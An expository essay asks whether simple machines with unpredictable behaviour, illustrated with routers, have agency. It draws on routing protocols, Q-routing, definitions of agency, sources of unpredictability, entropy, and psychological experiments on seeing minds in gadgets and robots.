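# Whether simple machines with unpredictable behaviour have agency

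## The router example, agency and unpredictability

The way people talk about unpredictable devices raises the question of whether a simple machine can have agency, the capacity to act rather than merely have things happen in it. For example, a home router restarts several times an hour for a reason its owner cannot find. The owner changes the settings and swaps the cables, but the router keeps restarting, and the owner says it has a mind of its own.

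Real routers do behave like this. On a manufacturer's support forum, txbesmer (2022), in *AX12 RAX120 Constantly Rebooting*, described a router that had, for the third time in a year, begun restarting about ten times an hour. A factory reset had not helped on an earlier occasion, and a replacement unit developed the same problem. The router ran steadily again after a night unplugged, so the owner concluded that heat was the cause. TP-Link, another manufacturer, advises customers to check, among other things, the power adapter, the ventilation and whether someone has turned on the router's automatic restart function. People also commonly describe routers as if they had minds. Tom's Guide's *What To Do if Your Router Needs Constant Reboots* says that a router "can get confused" when it is overworked.

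Most people who talk this way would take it back if pressed. Taken literally, the owner's remark contains two claims. The first is that the router is an agent, so that restarting is something it does, perhaps intentionally. The second is that the unpredictability of the restarts is a reason to think so. But a device could have either agency or unpredictability without the other. The question is therefore whether unprompted and unpredictable behaviour in a simple device is evidence that the device is an agent, or even part of what makes it one, and in which sense of "agent".

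### What routers do unasked

A router is a small computer that passes data between networks. The data travels in packets, short blocks that each carry the address of their destination. When a packet comes in, the router looks up the address in its routing table, which pairs destinations with neighbouring machines, and sends the packet to the neighbour listed for that address. Each router along the way does the same until the packet reaches its destination.

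Links fail and new ones appear, so routers have to update their tables, and they send one another messages about the routes they have. Under the Routing Information Protocol (RIP), an old and simple set of rules for this, each router sends its neighbours a summary of its table every 30 seconds, as Saylor Academy's *Routing Information Protocol (RIP)* explains. The router sends this summary without being asked, and the standard calls it an "unsolicited Response message", in a sentence quoted in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2017). Malkin (1998), in *RIP Version 2*, granted that newer protocols are far superior. RIP is still a useful example because its workings are easy to follow. A home router with a single line to the outside has little use for such messages, but it also transmits without being asked. A Wi-Fi router typically announces its network about ten times a second.

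Spontaneous activity is output that no current input triggers. RIP routers produce it, but they also send triggered updates when a route changes or disappears.

*The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) reports on routers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in 1988 that each sent a spontaneous message every 120 seconds. Within hours of being started up, the routers on the network were all sending at the same moment, although no signal coordinated them. The paper proposes a mechanism for this synchronization.

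Suppose that a router resets its timer only after it has finished its own message and dealt with any that came in meanwhile, and that each of these jobs takes about a tenth of a second. Router A's timer runs out and A starts work. Before it has finished, router B's timer runs out too. Each router now has to handle both messages before it can reset its timer. Both finish two tenths of a second after A began, so they start the next countdown together. They stay in step until small irregularities in their timers happen to separate them. A group of routers in step also takes longer over each round than a single router, because every member has to process all the others' messages. The group's messages therefore go out later and later relative to the rest of the network, and when its timing overlaps with another router's, that router joins the group.

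Floyd and Jacobson simulated 20 such routers, starting out of step, with an average interval of 121 seconds and a random variation of up to a tenth of a second either way. In one run, all 20 were sending together by the end of the simulation, which covered just over a day. In another, identical except for the random numbers, they never fell into step. Adding a single router can turn a network that is almost always out of step into one that is almost always in step.

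Routing messages can disrupt other traffic when they accumulate. In 1992 Floyd and Jacobson sent runs of a thousand test packets from Berkeley towards Harvard and MIT and lost at least 3 per cent of the packets in every run. In one run to MIT the losses came 90 seconds apart. Packets were lost because routers could not forward them while processing routing updates, though it remained unclear whether those updates were synchronized. To prevent synchronization, Floyd and Jacobson recommended drawing each interval between updates at random from between half and one and a half times the average, which for RIP means 15 to 45 seconds. The rules reproduced in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia also add randomness to triggered updates. After sending one, a router must set a timer to a random time between one and five seconds, to limit how often such updates go out.

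So a working router may send packets that nobody requested, at times that an observer of the line can't predict, because engineers designed it that way to keep the network running smoothly. The example also shows that surroundings can affect spontaneous activity. In the simulated routers, an incoming message does not trigger the periodic message, but it can delay the next one by a fraction of a second, and the whole effect depends on those delays.

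### Five routers

The owner's complaint runs several features together: activity without prompting, failure of forecasts, and a suspicion of purpose. Five imaginary routers keep them apart.

| Case | What it does |
|---|---|
| Plain router | Forwards each packet by a fixed table and does nothing else |
| Timed router | Forwards packets in the same way, and sends a status message at fixed intervals |
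| Noisy router | Forwards packets in the same way, and sends further packets at moments set by a physical noise source, whatever the traffic |
| Faulty router | Restarts for a reason its owner cannot find and a technician can |
| Learning router | Changes its table to shorten measured delivery times, and sometimes tries a route at random |

The plain router has no spontaneous activity. The timed router has some, but anyone with a watch can predict it. The noisy router's spontaneous activity is unpredictable, while the faulty router is unpredictable to one person but not to another. Only the learning router seems to get better at a task.

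Its model is Q-routing, a method that Boyan and Littman, in *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks*, tested in simulated networks. Q-routing belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of computing in which a program adjusts its behaviour according to measured results. Each router keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(d, y) is the time that a packet for destination d should take if it goes by way of neighbour y. The router sends each packet to the neighbour with the lowest entry, and that neighbour at once returns its own best estimate, t, of the time remaining. If the packet waited q in the queue and spent s in transmission, the router revises its entry:

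new estimate = old estimate + η × (q + s + t − old estimate)

The learning rate η determines how far one measurement shifts the estimate, and Boyan and Littman usually set it at 0.5. Suppose the old estimate was 10 units of time, and the packet waited 2, took 1 to transmit and had an estimated 5 to go. These times add up to 8, so the new estimate is 9, halfway from 10 to 8.

This rule produces fairly capable behaviour, although each router applies it with only local information. On an irregular grid of 36 routers with light traffic, Q-routing did about as well as a fixed table of shortest paths, after an initial period of inefficiency. Under heavy traffic, the shortest paths clogged two routers in the middle of the grid, while Q-routing sent some of the traffic on a longer route across the top. When Boyan and Littman cut links during a run, the routers soon found other routes. But after traffic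 had risen and then fallen again, the tables never returned to the shortest paths, because a router updates only the entry for the neighbour it uses. If it once overestimates the delivery time of a good route, it may never use that route again and so never correct the estimate.

The usual solution is to try other routes at random occasionally. Boyan and Littman rejected this because a network never stops changing, so the trials would never end, and because packets sent in poor directions lengthen the queues for everyone. They instead tested a variant called "full echo", in which a router requests estimates from all its neighbours before each decision. The learning router's random trials are therefore an addition to Q-routing, made for the sake of the example. With them, one machine has both a tendency towards an outcome and an element of chance, so we can ask which of them matters for agency.

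### Three grades of agency

"Agent" can mean more or less, and a good part of the disagreement about machines comes from people meaning different amounts.

In the least demanding sense, an agent is something that does things. A router does something when it sends a packet, in roughly the way that an engine does when it turns a wheel, whereas dust settling on the router is something that happens to it. Even this claim can be disputed, because every event inside a router has causes outside it, such as the power supply and the person who wrote the program. Anyone who makes the claim has to explain why sending the packet is the router's own doing rather than theirs.

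Behaviour is goal-directed when it tends towards one outcome from many starting points and despite disturbances. One delivered packet is therefore weak evidence that a router pursues a goal. Cutting links and checking whether packets still get through is a better test, because it shows whether the router still reaches that outcome when the usual path is gone.

Acting for reasons is the grade of agency that philosophers mostly have in mind when they write about human action. A woman who unplugs her router because she believes it has overheated acts on a belief and a wish, and we can ask whether the belief was true and whether unplugging the router was sensible given that belief. Her belief is about the router. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, and they disagree over whether any state of a machine has it in its own right.

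Agency can be divided into three grades: doing something, pursuing a goal, and acting for reasons. Each grade requires the ones before it but not the ones after. Even if the noisy router does something when it emits a packet, that doesn't show that it wants anything. The owner who says the router has a mind is attributing the highest grade to it, based on behaviour that might at best support the lowest.

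Computer scientists' definitions of an agent range from permissive to strict. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, listed ten and found no general agreement. The most permissive comes from Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, which defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser objected that if receiving input is sensing and producing output is acting, every program is an agent. A plain router would then be an agent too. Hayes-Roth, by contrast, required an agent to reason about what it perceives, and Brustoloni required it to act purposefully in the real world, which excludes all software.

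Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 definition, also in the collection, sets four conditions for what they call a weak notion of agency. An agent must operate without direct human intervention and have some control over its actions and internal state (autonomy), exchange messages with other agents (social ability), respond in good time to changes around it (reactivity), and take the initiative in pursuing goals as well as responding (pro-activeness). An ordinary router running RIP meets the first three fairly easily, because it works for months untended, exchanges messages with its neighbours in a common format, and reports a lost route promptly. Pro-activeness is harder to judge. The router sends a message every 30 seconds, which is more than a response, but whether this counts as taking the initiative in pursuit of a goal depends on how strictly one defines a goal.

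Franklin and Graesser themselves define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. They test this definition on extreme cases. A payroll program fails because its output does not normally alter its later input, and because it runs once and then stays idle until someone calls it again. A bacterium passes, and so does a thermostat, which has one or two senses, a single action and a control structure they describe as absurdly simple. They accept this result as a risk of offering any definition.

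Whether the learning router is an agent depends on what "its own agenda" means. Franklin and Graesser count goals that a designer has built in, so a thermostat qualifies. On that reading the learning router does too, because it measures delivery times and alters its table, which changes the times it will measure next. Someone who thinks that a borrowed goal is not one's own will deny that either is an agent. The timed router resembles a case that Franklin and Graesser left open. Discussing a looser definition from IBM, they asked whether a payroll program would become an agent if it called itself on a certain day of the month.

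None of the ten definitions requires an agent to be unpredictable. According to the *Agency* entry on LessWrong, an internet forum much concerned with artificial intelligence, the more of an agent something is, the better one can predict its actions from its goals. Judging between that view and the router owner's requires knowing what makes a thing unpredictable.

### Four sources of unpredictability

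A thing is unpredictable to somebody: to a given observer, with given knowledge and computing power. Forecasts fail for at least four reasons.

Missing information is the most familiar source of unpredictability. For 18 months the broadband in the Welsh village of Aberhosan failed every morning. Engineers from Openreach, the company that maintains most of Britain's telephone and broadband lines, tested the network, found nothing wrong, and replaced long stretches of cable to no effect. Openreach's *Second-hand TV wipes out broadband for entire village* describes how a team then walked through the village at six in the morning with a spectrum analyser, a device that detects electrical interference. At seven they picked up a large burst of interference, caused by a resident switching on an old television. The villagers could predict from experience when the broadband would fail, but they couldn't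 predict what effect any attempted fix would have, because they didn't know about the television. The owner of the faulty router also lacks information about the cause, and can't even predict when it will fail.

When an outcome is due to chance, no further information would let an observer predict it. On the standard reading of quantum physics, nothing about a radioactive atom today settles when it will decay, although half of any large sample will decay within a known time. The noisy router is unpredictable in this way if its noise comes from a similar process. If the noise comes instead from the jostling of electrons in a warm resistor, a physicist might attribute the unpredictability to an enormous amount of missing information. No observer could gather that information, so for practical purposes the packets are random, and an observer can predict the frequencies of outcomes but not what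 will happen to a single packet. The LessWrong post *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* gives some importance to this remaining predictability, since someone who expects random behaviour has a prediction of a kind and is better placed than someone who can form no useful expectation at all.

Chaos arises in systems that follow fixed laws but in which tiny differences grow. Suppose a rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any whole-number part, and repeats. Starting from 0.3 gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then the same four numbers again. Starting from 0.301 gives nearly the same series at first, 0.602, 0.204, 0.408, 0.816, but by the eighth step the first series is at 0.8 and the second at 0.056. Because the gap doubles at every step, measuring the starting point ten times as accurately extends a reliable forecast by only three or four steps, and weather forecasts have the same problem.

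The last source of unpredictability is computation with no known shortcut. Rule 30 starts with a row of cells, all white except one black cell in the middle. A cell in the next row is black if either its left-hand neighbour was black, or the cell itself or its right-hand neighbour was black, but not if both conditions held. The middle column then runs black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no evident pattern. The system involves no chance, and an observer can know everything about it. Yet to learn the colour of the middle cell in the millionth row, the observer has in practice to work through the rows before it, since nobody has published a much quicker way.

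These sources can look identical from outside. Floyd and Jacobson noted that a router can take its random delays from a pseudo-random number generator, and referred to one that programmers call the minimal standard. It multiplies the last number by 16,807, divides by 2,147,483,647 and keeps the remainder. Starting from 1, it gives 16,807, then 282,475,249, then 1,622,650,073. An observer on the line sees delays as irregular as the noisy router's. Anyone who knows the rule and the starting number can predict every delay, and can calculate the thousandth without working out the others, so the delays are unpredictable only to an observer who lacks that information.

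Anyone who has the table, the schedule and a view of the incoming traffic can predict what the plain and timed routers will do. Someone who sees only the outgoing line will fail to predict most packets, because they do not know what is coming in. The learning router is unpredictable for several reasons. Its trials are random or pseudo-random, and the observer lacks information about the queues elsewhere in the network. Even someone with a full record of both would have no obvious way to work out the table after a month except to apply the update rule packet by packet. None of the five routers is chaotic by design, though a whole network of learning routers might come closer to chaos. Boyan and Littman found that under heavy load the "full echo" variant kept switching most of the cross-network traffic between two bottlenecks and never settled, but this does not prove chaos in the strict sense.

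### Entropy

Entropy puts a number on uncertainty. It is the average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits, and the formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible outcome and the sum runs over all of them. A fair coin has two outcomes with probability ½ each. The logarithm of ½ to base 2 is −1, so each outcome contributes half a bit and the toss has an entropy of one bit, as much as the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question supplies. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since a bet on heads is usually right. A coin with two heads has none.

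If the noisy router has a 50% chance of sending an extra packet each second, independent of earlier seconds, it produces one bit of entropy per second, the same as a coin tossed every second. A RIP router that draws its intervals uniformly from between 15 and 45 seconds has thirty equally likely one-second slots, which gives about 4.9 bits per message. The timed router produces no entropy for an observer who knows its schedule.

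That qualification matters most for the faulty router. Suppose it restarts ten times an hour, like the one on the support forum, and its owner knows only this rate. For the owner, each minute has a one-in-six chance of a restart and an entropy of about 0.65 bits. A technician, though, has discovered that the router restarts whenever its processor passes a certain temperature, and has a thermometer on the casing. For the technician, the entropy of the same minute is close to zero.

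## Why people see minds in unpredictable machines

The router's owner is likely to say that it has a mind of its own, though the technician is not. Psychologists treat such remarks as anthropomorphism, which means attributing humanlike mental states to something that is not human. The habit is common with computers. Luczak, Roetting and Schmidt found in 2003 that 79 per cent of participants scolded their computers for failing to do what they wanted, and 73 per cent swore at them. People can swear at a computer without believing that it hears them, so researchers have had to find out both what prompts such talk and how seriously people mean it.

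### The wish to predict and control

An old explanation is that people imagine minds where they do not know the causes. In a discussion of religion in 1757, David Hume argued that people who are ignorant of causes and anxious about the future come to imagine those causes as beings with thoughts and passions like their own. The modern version relies on what the psychologist Robert White in 1959 called effectance motivation. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* defines this as the desire to deal effectively with one's surroundings by controlling, predicting and understanding them. *Social Cognition Unbound* lists it as one of three factors that account for much of the variation in anthropomorphism, along with how readily a thing brings knowledge about humans to mind and how much the observer wants company. Lonely people, for instance, are more inclined to see human traits in their pets and gadgets.

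Imagining a mind can help people predict a machine because they already know a great deal about people. An owner who knows nothing about processors still knows about stubbornness and bad moods, and can use that knowledge to explain what a router has done and guess what it will do next. If unpredictable behaviour makes people want an explanation more, we should expect them to explain unpredictable machines this way more often.

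Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested this prediction in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*. In their account, it applies only if the object can remind people of a human, and people may instead use a more suitable concept if one comes to mind. The technician has a more suitable concept, overheating. The theory therefore explains why only the owner sees a mind in the router, without assuming that it has one.

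Earlier evidence for the theory had gaps. *The Role of Control in Attributing Intentional Agency to Inanimate Objects* (Barrett and Johnson, 2003) found that participants who could not control a set of moving marbles described them in more intentional terms than participants who could. But the study only counted the anthropomorphic words people used, and, as Waytz and colleagues point out, people without control may simply have had more to say. *Negativity Bias in Attribution of External Agency* (Morewedge, 2009) found that people are more likely to see an intentional agent behind an event if it is unexpected or bad, but did not directly measure whether they attribute intentions to the nonhuman thing that surprised or harmed them.

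In *When I Need a Human*, Epley, Waytz and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate two dogs, one of which a separate group had judged less predictable. Participants rated the less predictable dog higher on traits such as having a conscious will, and those with a strong desire for control rated both dogs higher. However, the dogs may have differed in ways other than predictability that explain why one was rated higher.

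### Computers and gadgets

Waytz and colleagues first surveyed 49 students, asking how often their computer or its software gave them problems and how far the computer appeared to have a mind of its own. Students who reported more frequent problems tended to say that the computer appeared more to have a mind of its own, with a correlation of 0.52. Another 63 students answered a question about whether their computer behaved as if it had its own beliefs and desires, and the correlation with reported problems was 0.34. Reported malfunction was thus associated with about 27 per cent of the variation in the first set of answers and 12 per cent in the second.

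Both questions concern what a computer appears to have, or behaves as if it has, so a student could agree without believing that the computer really has it. A correlation also can't show that unpredictability is the cause. Waytz and colleagues mention other possible causes, including how unpleasant the malfunctions were, how long the student had owned the computer and how much they knew about it. For example, a student who knows little about computers may have more problems with them and also be more willing to describe them as having minds.

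Waytz and colleagues tested whether unpredictability causes people to see minds in machines by writing two descriptions of each of 30 robotic gadgets. One gadget was Clocky, an alarm clock in the form of a furry animal. In the predictable version, the user can program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they press the snooze button. In the unpredictable version, Clocky does one or the other and the user can't tell which. Each of 32 participants read the unpredictable version for half of the gadgets and the predictable version for the rest. They then rated how far each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will and consciousness, and how far it experienced emotions. The instructions were to take the questions literally.

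On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the unpredictable gadgets an average rating of 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. The difference is statistically reliable, and it can't be due to differences between the gadgets, because every gadget appeared in both versions. But it is small, about a third of the standard deviation of the ratings.

The two versions also differ in how much control the user has. A user who can program Clocky controls it and knows what it will do, while a user of the other version has neither that control nor that knowledge. Participants rated their control at 5.11 for the predictable gadgets and 2.85 for the unpredictable ones. Waytz and colleagues used these ratings to check that the descriptions had worked, and did not ask how predictable the gadgets seemed. So the lack of control might have produced the higher ratings of mind. The wording might have contributed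 too, since only the predictable versions reminded participants that they could program the gadget.

A person may be able to predict a machine but not control it, or the reverse. The owner of the timed router may have no way to change when it sends its status message, but can predict the message to the second. The user of a coin-tossing app decides when to toss but cannot predict the result. An experiment that included both kinds of gadget could show whether people attribute minds to things they can't predict or to things they can't control. The marble experiment does not settle this, since someone who controls a marble can usually also predict it.

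Participants also rated the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so they weren't just giving them higher scores on everything. But Morewedge's finding about bad events remains a possible explanation, because an alarm clock that might do either of two things is a nuisance as well as a surprise.

### Brain activity

People might say a gadget has a mind as a figure of speech, even when told to answer literally. Waytz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 23 volunteers in a functional magnetic resonance imaging scanner, which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. The volunteers first learned which gadgets were predictable and had to answer every question correctly on a quiz about this. In the scanner, they rated how much each gadget had a mind of its own, and again rated the unpredictable ones higher.

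Only one area of the brain was significantly more active when participants rated the unpredictable gadgets. It spanned the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the neighbouring anterior cingulate. Many earlier studies had found activity there when people think about other people's minds. Its activity also rose and fell with that of other areas that researchers associate with such thinking. Areas that usually respond to lifelike movement, or to unpredictability itself, showed no difference. Waytz and colleagues concluded that seeing a mind in a gadget may be more than a metaphor.

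The brain-scan evidence is weaker than it may sound. Waytz and colleagues note that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also processes prediction errors, which an unpredictable gadget might be expected to cause. They relied on the pattern of connected areas to exclude this explanation, but much the same network is active when people rest in a scanner. The volunteers were also answering a question about minds throughout, and the unpredictable gadgets may have made them consider it more seriously without convincing them that a gadget has a mind. Four of the 23 volunteers gave every gadget the lowest possible rating.

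### Robots

In the next experiment, 55 visitors to a science museum in Chicago each asked ten yes-or-no questions of a computer that supposedly ran the operating system of Asimo, a humanoid robot. The answers came in a random order, whatever the questions were. One group got five yeses and five noes, another got eight yeses and two noes, and a third got two yeses and eight noes. Nobody could control the answers, so this experiment comes closer to varying predictability alone than the one with gadgets.

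Waytz and colleagues found that the visitors attributed more mind to the robot with evenly split answers than to the other two taken together. Its average rating was 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 1.57 for the robot that mostly said yes and 1.26 for the one that mostly said no. When it was compared with each of the others separately, only the difference from the robot that mostly said no was statistically significant. Visitors liked all three about equally, which counts against the idea that they attributed more mind to the evenly split robot because it annoyed them.

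The entropy of the answers doesn't match the visitors' impressions very well. An even split has an entropy of one bit per answer, and an eight-to-two split has about 0.72 bits, whichever answer is more common. Yet on another scale from 1 to 5, visitors rated the predictability of the robot that mostly said no at 3.79 and that of the robot that mostly said yes at only 2.88, not far above the 2.42 for the even split. (One passage in the paper describes the unpredictable robot as the more predictable, but the table of averages clearly shows the opposite.) Waytz and colleagues suggest that "no" may more often have been the right answer to what visitors asked. If so, the visitors' sense of unpredictability depended partly on whether the answers made sense, which can't be measured from the series of yeses and noes alone.

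Waytz and colleagues then kept the machine's behaviour the same and varied people's incentive to predict it. They showed 63 people six short videos of a robot called R1, each of which stopped before the robot finished its task. In one, R1 was about to put dishes either in the drawers or on the counter. Some participants had to predict which it would do and earned a dollar for each correct prediction. The others only read the two possibilities. Everyone rated R1 before seeing how the videos ended, and those paid for correct predictions attributed more mind to it.

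The robot behaved identically for both groups, so nothing about R1 can explain the difference in ratings. This is perhaps the paper's most useful result for judging the router owner's remark, because an owner who has to get through a day of video calls has a strong interest in knowing when the router will restart. This interest alone may make the router seem more like an agent. However, the group predicting for money also rated R1 somewhat higher on qualities such as usefulness and efficiency. That difference was not statistically significant by itself, but the analysis did not show that the effect on ratings of mind was any larger. Prediction and payment may have led people to rate the robot more highly in general.

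The ratings in all four of these experiments were low:

| What participants rated | Scale | Lower average | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgets on paper | 1 to 7 | 1.69 (predictable) | 2.02 (unpredictable) |
| Gadgets in the scanner | 1 to 5 | 1.58 (predictable) | 2.73 (unpredictable) |
| Asimo | 1 to 5 | 1.26 (mostly no), 1.57 (mostly yes) | 1.87 (even split) |
| R1 | 1 to 7 | 1.65 (no prediction) | 2.20 (paid prediction) |

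Every average falls below the middle of its scale, so participants on average denied that the machines had minds. They denied it a little less firmly when the machine was unpredictable or when they had a reason to predict it. A few people may have given high ratings, but the low averages don't suggest that most people who say a machine has a mind literally believe it. The highest average comes from the scanner study, which asked only whether a gadget had "a mind of its own". People use this idiom for things that don't work as they should, and they may agree with it more readily than with the claim that a gadget is conscious.

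Nearly all the questions concerned the highest grade of agency. Participants rated the machine on intentions, desires, free will and feelings, but nobody asked them whether it did anything or pursued a goal. They might have been much more willing to say that it did.

### Whether a mind makes a machine easier to predict

If people imagine minds in order to predict things, imagining a mind should make a thing seem more predictable. Waytz and colleagues tested this with 42 people, who watched videos of a puppy, some moving geometric shapes, the alarm clock Clocky and Kismet, a robot with a face. The researchers told them to get inside the minds of two of the four and think about them as they would about a person. For the other two, they told participants to stay detached and think only about the behaviour they could observe. After writing a short piece about each, participants rated how well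 they understood it and how well they could predict what it would do.

Participants felt better able to understand and predict things after thinking of them as people. The effect was modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Waytz and colleagues did not test whether the participants' predictions were actually more accurate. They also compared thinking about a mind only with thinking about bare behaviour, and left out the kind of explanation a technician would give. Someone who has to describe Clocky's movements without knowing what causes them will naturally feel that they understand little. Someone who knew about its motor and wheels might have felt more confident than either group.

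People can feel that they understand something and be wrong. Whitson and Galinsky found in 2008 that people who experience a loss of control are more likely to see meaningful patterns in random information. Waytz and colleagues cite this as another way, besides anthropomorphism, that people satisfy their wish for control. If that wish can make people see patterns that aren't there, the fact that it also makes them see a mind in a router is weak evidence that the router has one.

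Seeing a mind in a machine may still help in practice. Suppose the owner of the faulty router notices that it "sulks" on hot afternoons. The owner can now predict some of the restarts, because the router restarts when it overheats. The prediction relies on noticing the weather, and it would work equally well if the owner didn't think of the router as sulking.

### Purpose and noise

To check whether people simply associate unpredictability with human beings, Waytz and colleagues surveyed 39 people. Of these, 24 said that predictable movement was more typical of a human than movement that could go either of two ways at random. When asked whether a predictable or an unpredictable device would remind them more of a human, 15 chose predictable, 17 chose unpredictable and 7 chose neither.

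Other research suggests that people look for purpose when they attribute minds. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes, and viewers tended to describe it as a story about characters. Heider later wrote that the events in the film are chaos if one sees them only as movements, but form a unified structure once one sees motives behind them. Waytz and colleagues cite several brain imaging studies in which areas involved in thinking about minds were more active when people watched shapes move in a social or intentional way than when the movement was random or mechanical.

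In some experiments, unpredictable things seem to people to have more of a mind, while in others, things that move randomly seem to have less of one. These results would conflict only if the unpredictable gadgets in the first group had acted randomly and pointlessly, and most did not. Clocky, an alarm clock, either runs away or jumps on its owner, and both make it hard to stay in bed. A pair of shoes responded to snow by either heating up or putting out claws, both of which would help the wearer walk. Nearly every gadget detected a situation and responded with one of two actions that a person might have chosen. Participants could see the purpose of the action even though they couldn't predict which one the gadget would take.

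R1's behaviour was similar, since putting dishes in drawers and putting them on a counter are both ways of tidying up. Asimo is a harder case because its answers really were random. But they came as replies to questions, from what visitors took to be a humanoid robot, so visitors could easily suppose there was thought behind them. No participant in any of the six studies rated a machine that only produced noise.

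Behaviour can also be surprising without being random. In *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch note that people suspect ulterior motives and risks when someone makes an unreasonably generous offer without explaining it well enough. Earlier research found a similar but weaker reaction when a robot called Nao made the offer. Such an offer is surprising because it seems to make little sense, and a hidden purpose would explain it. A burst of meaningless packets does not suggest a hidden purpose in the same way.

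This affects the five routers differently. The noisy router is in principle the most unpredictable, but its extra packets serve no visible purpose, so the experiments give little reason to expect that people would see a mind in it. They would be more likely to see one in the learning router, if they could watch it send packets by unexpected routes and still deliver them. The faulty router's restarts serve no purpose either, but they keep interrupting the owner, who could easily imagine that the router is doing it deliberately.

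### Surprise as a property of the object

The experiments show when people attribute minds to machines, but they show less about how the impression arises. One conjecture starts from the idea that the brain is always learning to predict what it will sense next. After handling a rock for a while, a person has nothing more to learn about how it will behave, and it stops being surprising. Nobody can predict the individual specks in television static, but they don't matter, so the viewer stops attending to them and predicts only the general look of the screen, which never changes.

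The movements of a live mouse hold people's attention, and nobody can predict them in detail, however long they watch. According to the conjecture, the brain learns to expect continual surprise from such things. It then treats the surprise as a property of the mouse, just as people call a film frightening although the fear is in the viewer. The mouse therefore seems to contain an inherently unpredictable source of activity, and people apply the same idea to other animals, to each other and to machines that seem alive.

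Surprise does not always lead people to see a mind, because they may have another explanation for it. A white shirt looks reddish under a red lamp, but people don't conclude that the shirt is red, since the lamp explains the colour. Similarly, someone watching complicated clockwork may be surprised by every movement and still attribute the surprise to not knowing how the gears fit together. A worm can seem less alive when one thinks of it as a vast number of tiny molecular machines, even though that doesn't make it easier to predict.

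Under the conjecture, a thing also seems to want an outcome if an observer can't predict its actions but can predict that they will tend to bring that outcome about. When a man reaches for his coffee, an observer can't predict exactly how his arm and fingers will move, but can safely predict that he will drink it. This would explain why Clocky differs from static. Both are unpredictable in detail, but only Clocky's behaviour has an outcome that an observer can predict.

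None of this is as well supported as the experimental findings. It fits the results for R1, because paying people to predict a robot makes its next move matter to them, as a mouse's movements do and specks of static do not. But Waytz and colleagues did not set out to test it, and their theory explains the same result without projected surprise. On their theory, people see minds in order to feel able to predict things, so a thing should become less surprising once it seems to have a mind. If the impression of a mind comes from projected surprise instead, the thing should keep seeming surprising for as long as the impression lasts. Participants reported that they could predict things better after thinking of them as people, which favours the theory of Waytz and colleagues. But they might have felt better able to predict what the puppy was after, and no better able to predict its next movement.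 The experiment had only one question about prediction, so it can't separate these possibilities.

If the conjecture is right, the impression of a mind comes from the observer's own surprise, so it depends as much on what the observer knows and cares about as on the object. The owner of the faulty router would stop seeing a mind in it after learning about the overheating, although the router would not have changed. In everyday life the impression is still often right, because most of the things that keep surprising people in ways that matter to them are animals or other people. It is less reliable for machines, which can be just as surprising for reasons that have nothing to do with minds.

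The noisy router would be a good test of the conjecture. People would first watch it send packets at moments they can't predict, then learn that a noisy resistor sets the timing. They still couldn't predict the packets, so if people see minds in things because they want to predict them, they would have as much reason as before to see one in the router. But they would now have an explanation for their surprise, so if the conjecture is right, the impression of a mind should fade. Waytz and colleagues' experiments don't settle this, because their participants never learned what made a gadget unpredictable.

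## Arguments that tie agency to unpredictability

The experiments with gadgets and robots don't settle whether people who see a mind in an unpredictable machine are mistaken. There are two ways to argue that they aren't. One is that agency simply is an observer's failure to predict a thing, in which case the router's owner couldn't be mistaken. The other is that a real agent has to be unpredictable to every outsider, so unpredictability is at least a sign of agency. These claims don't support each other. If an observer learns to predict a machine, the first claim implies that its agency has disappeared, while the second implies that it was never an agent.

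### Agency as a failure to predict

The case for this view begins with familiar experiences. A player who has learned that an opponent in a fighting game always rolls away when cornered can simply wait for the roll, and before long feels that he is playing against the computer. A better player may feel the same about him. A user whose program misbehaves can feel that something hostile is at work, while the programmer who wrote it sees a bug and starts looking for the cause. From such cases one can build an argument:

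1. People attribute agency to a thing when they can't explain or predict what it does, and stop when they can.
2. The thing itself need not change in between. Only the observer's knowledge changes.
3. No further fact about the thing makes one observer right and another wrong.
4. Therefore a thing's agency consists in some observer's inability to explain and predict it, and exists only relative to that observer.

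Premise 2 is true of the faulty router. Premise 1 is a claim about psychology, and the gadget experiments support it only in part, since the average ratings were low even for unpredictable machines. Even if both premises are true, they only describe when people attribute agency. Someone in a dark room may mistake a coat on a hook for a burglar. Turning on the light changes what the observer knows but not the coat, and the poor light that led to the mistake is not part of what makes someone a burglar. The argument needs premise 3 to get from how things seem to what they are.

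Imagining an observer who knows far more than we do lends support to premise 3. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, involves a being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly. People might look like machines to such a being. If the owner sees the router as an agent only out of ignorance, perhaps people see one another as agents for the same reason, and no observer's view is the true one.

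An opponent can grant that such a being is possible and still reject the conclusion. If the being predicts that a woman will unplug her router, she still unplugs it because she thinks it has overheated. Natural selection also offers a rival explanation of premise 1. Mistaking a harmless thing for an agent has minor consequences, but overlooking a dangerous agent may have serious ones, so people could have evolved a tendency to see too many agents. This explanation treats the owner's impression as a false alarm, and so assumes that some impressions of agency are correct.

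### Chance and missing forecasts

Dice are a problem for this view, because nobody can predict the next roll, yet few people treat dice as agents. A defender can answer that anyone who knows the odds can still predict that each face will come up about one time in six, and that what matters is the lack of any useful forecast, even a statistical one. Economists call this lack Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risk, where people know the probabilities.

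This refinement rules out entropy as a measure of agency. Entropy is calculated from the probability of each outcome, so an observer who doesn't know the probabilities can't calculate it. For an observer who knows that the noisy router sends a packet half the time, the router produces one bit of uncertainty every second. On the refined view, that observer should see no agency in the router, because the packets behave as expected, although an observer who had never heard of the noise source might see some.

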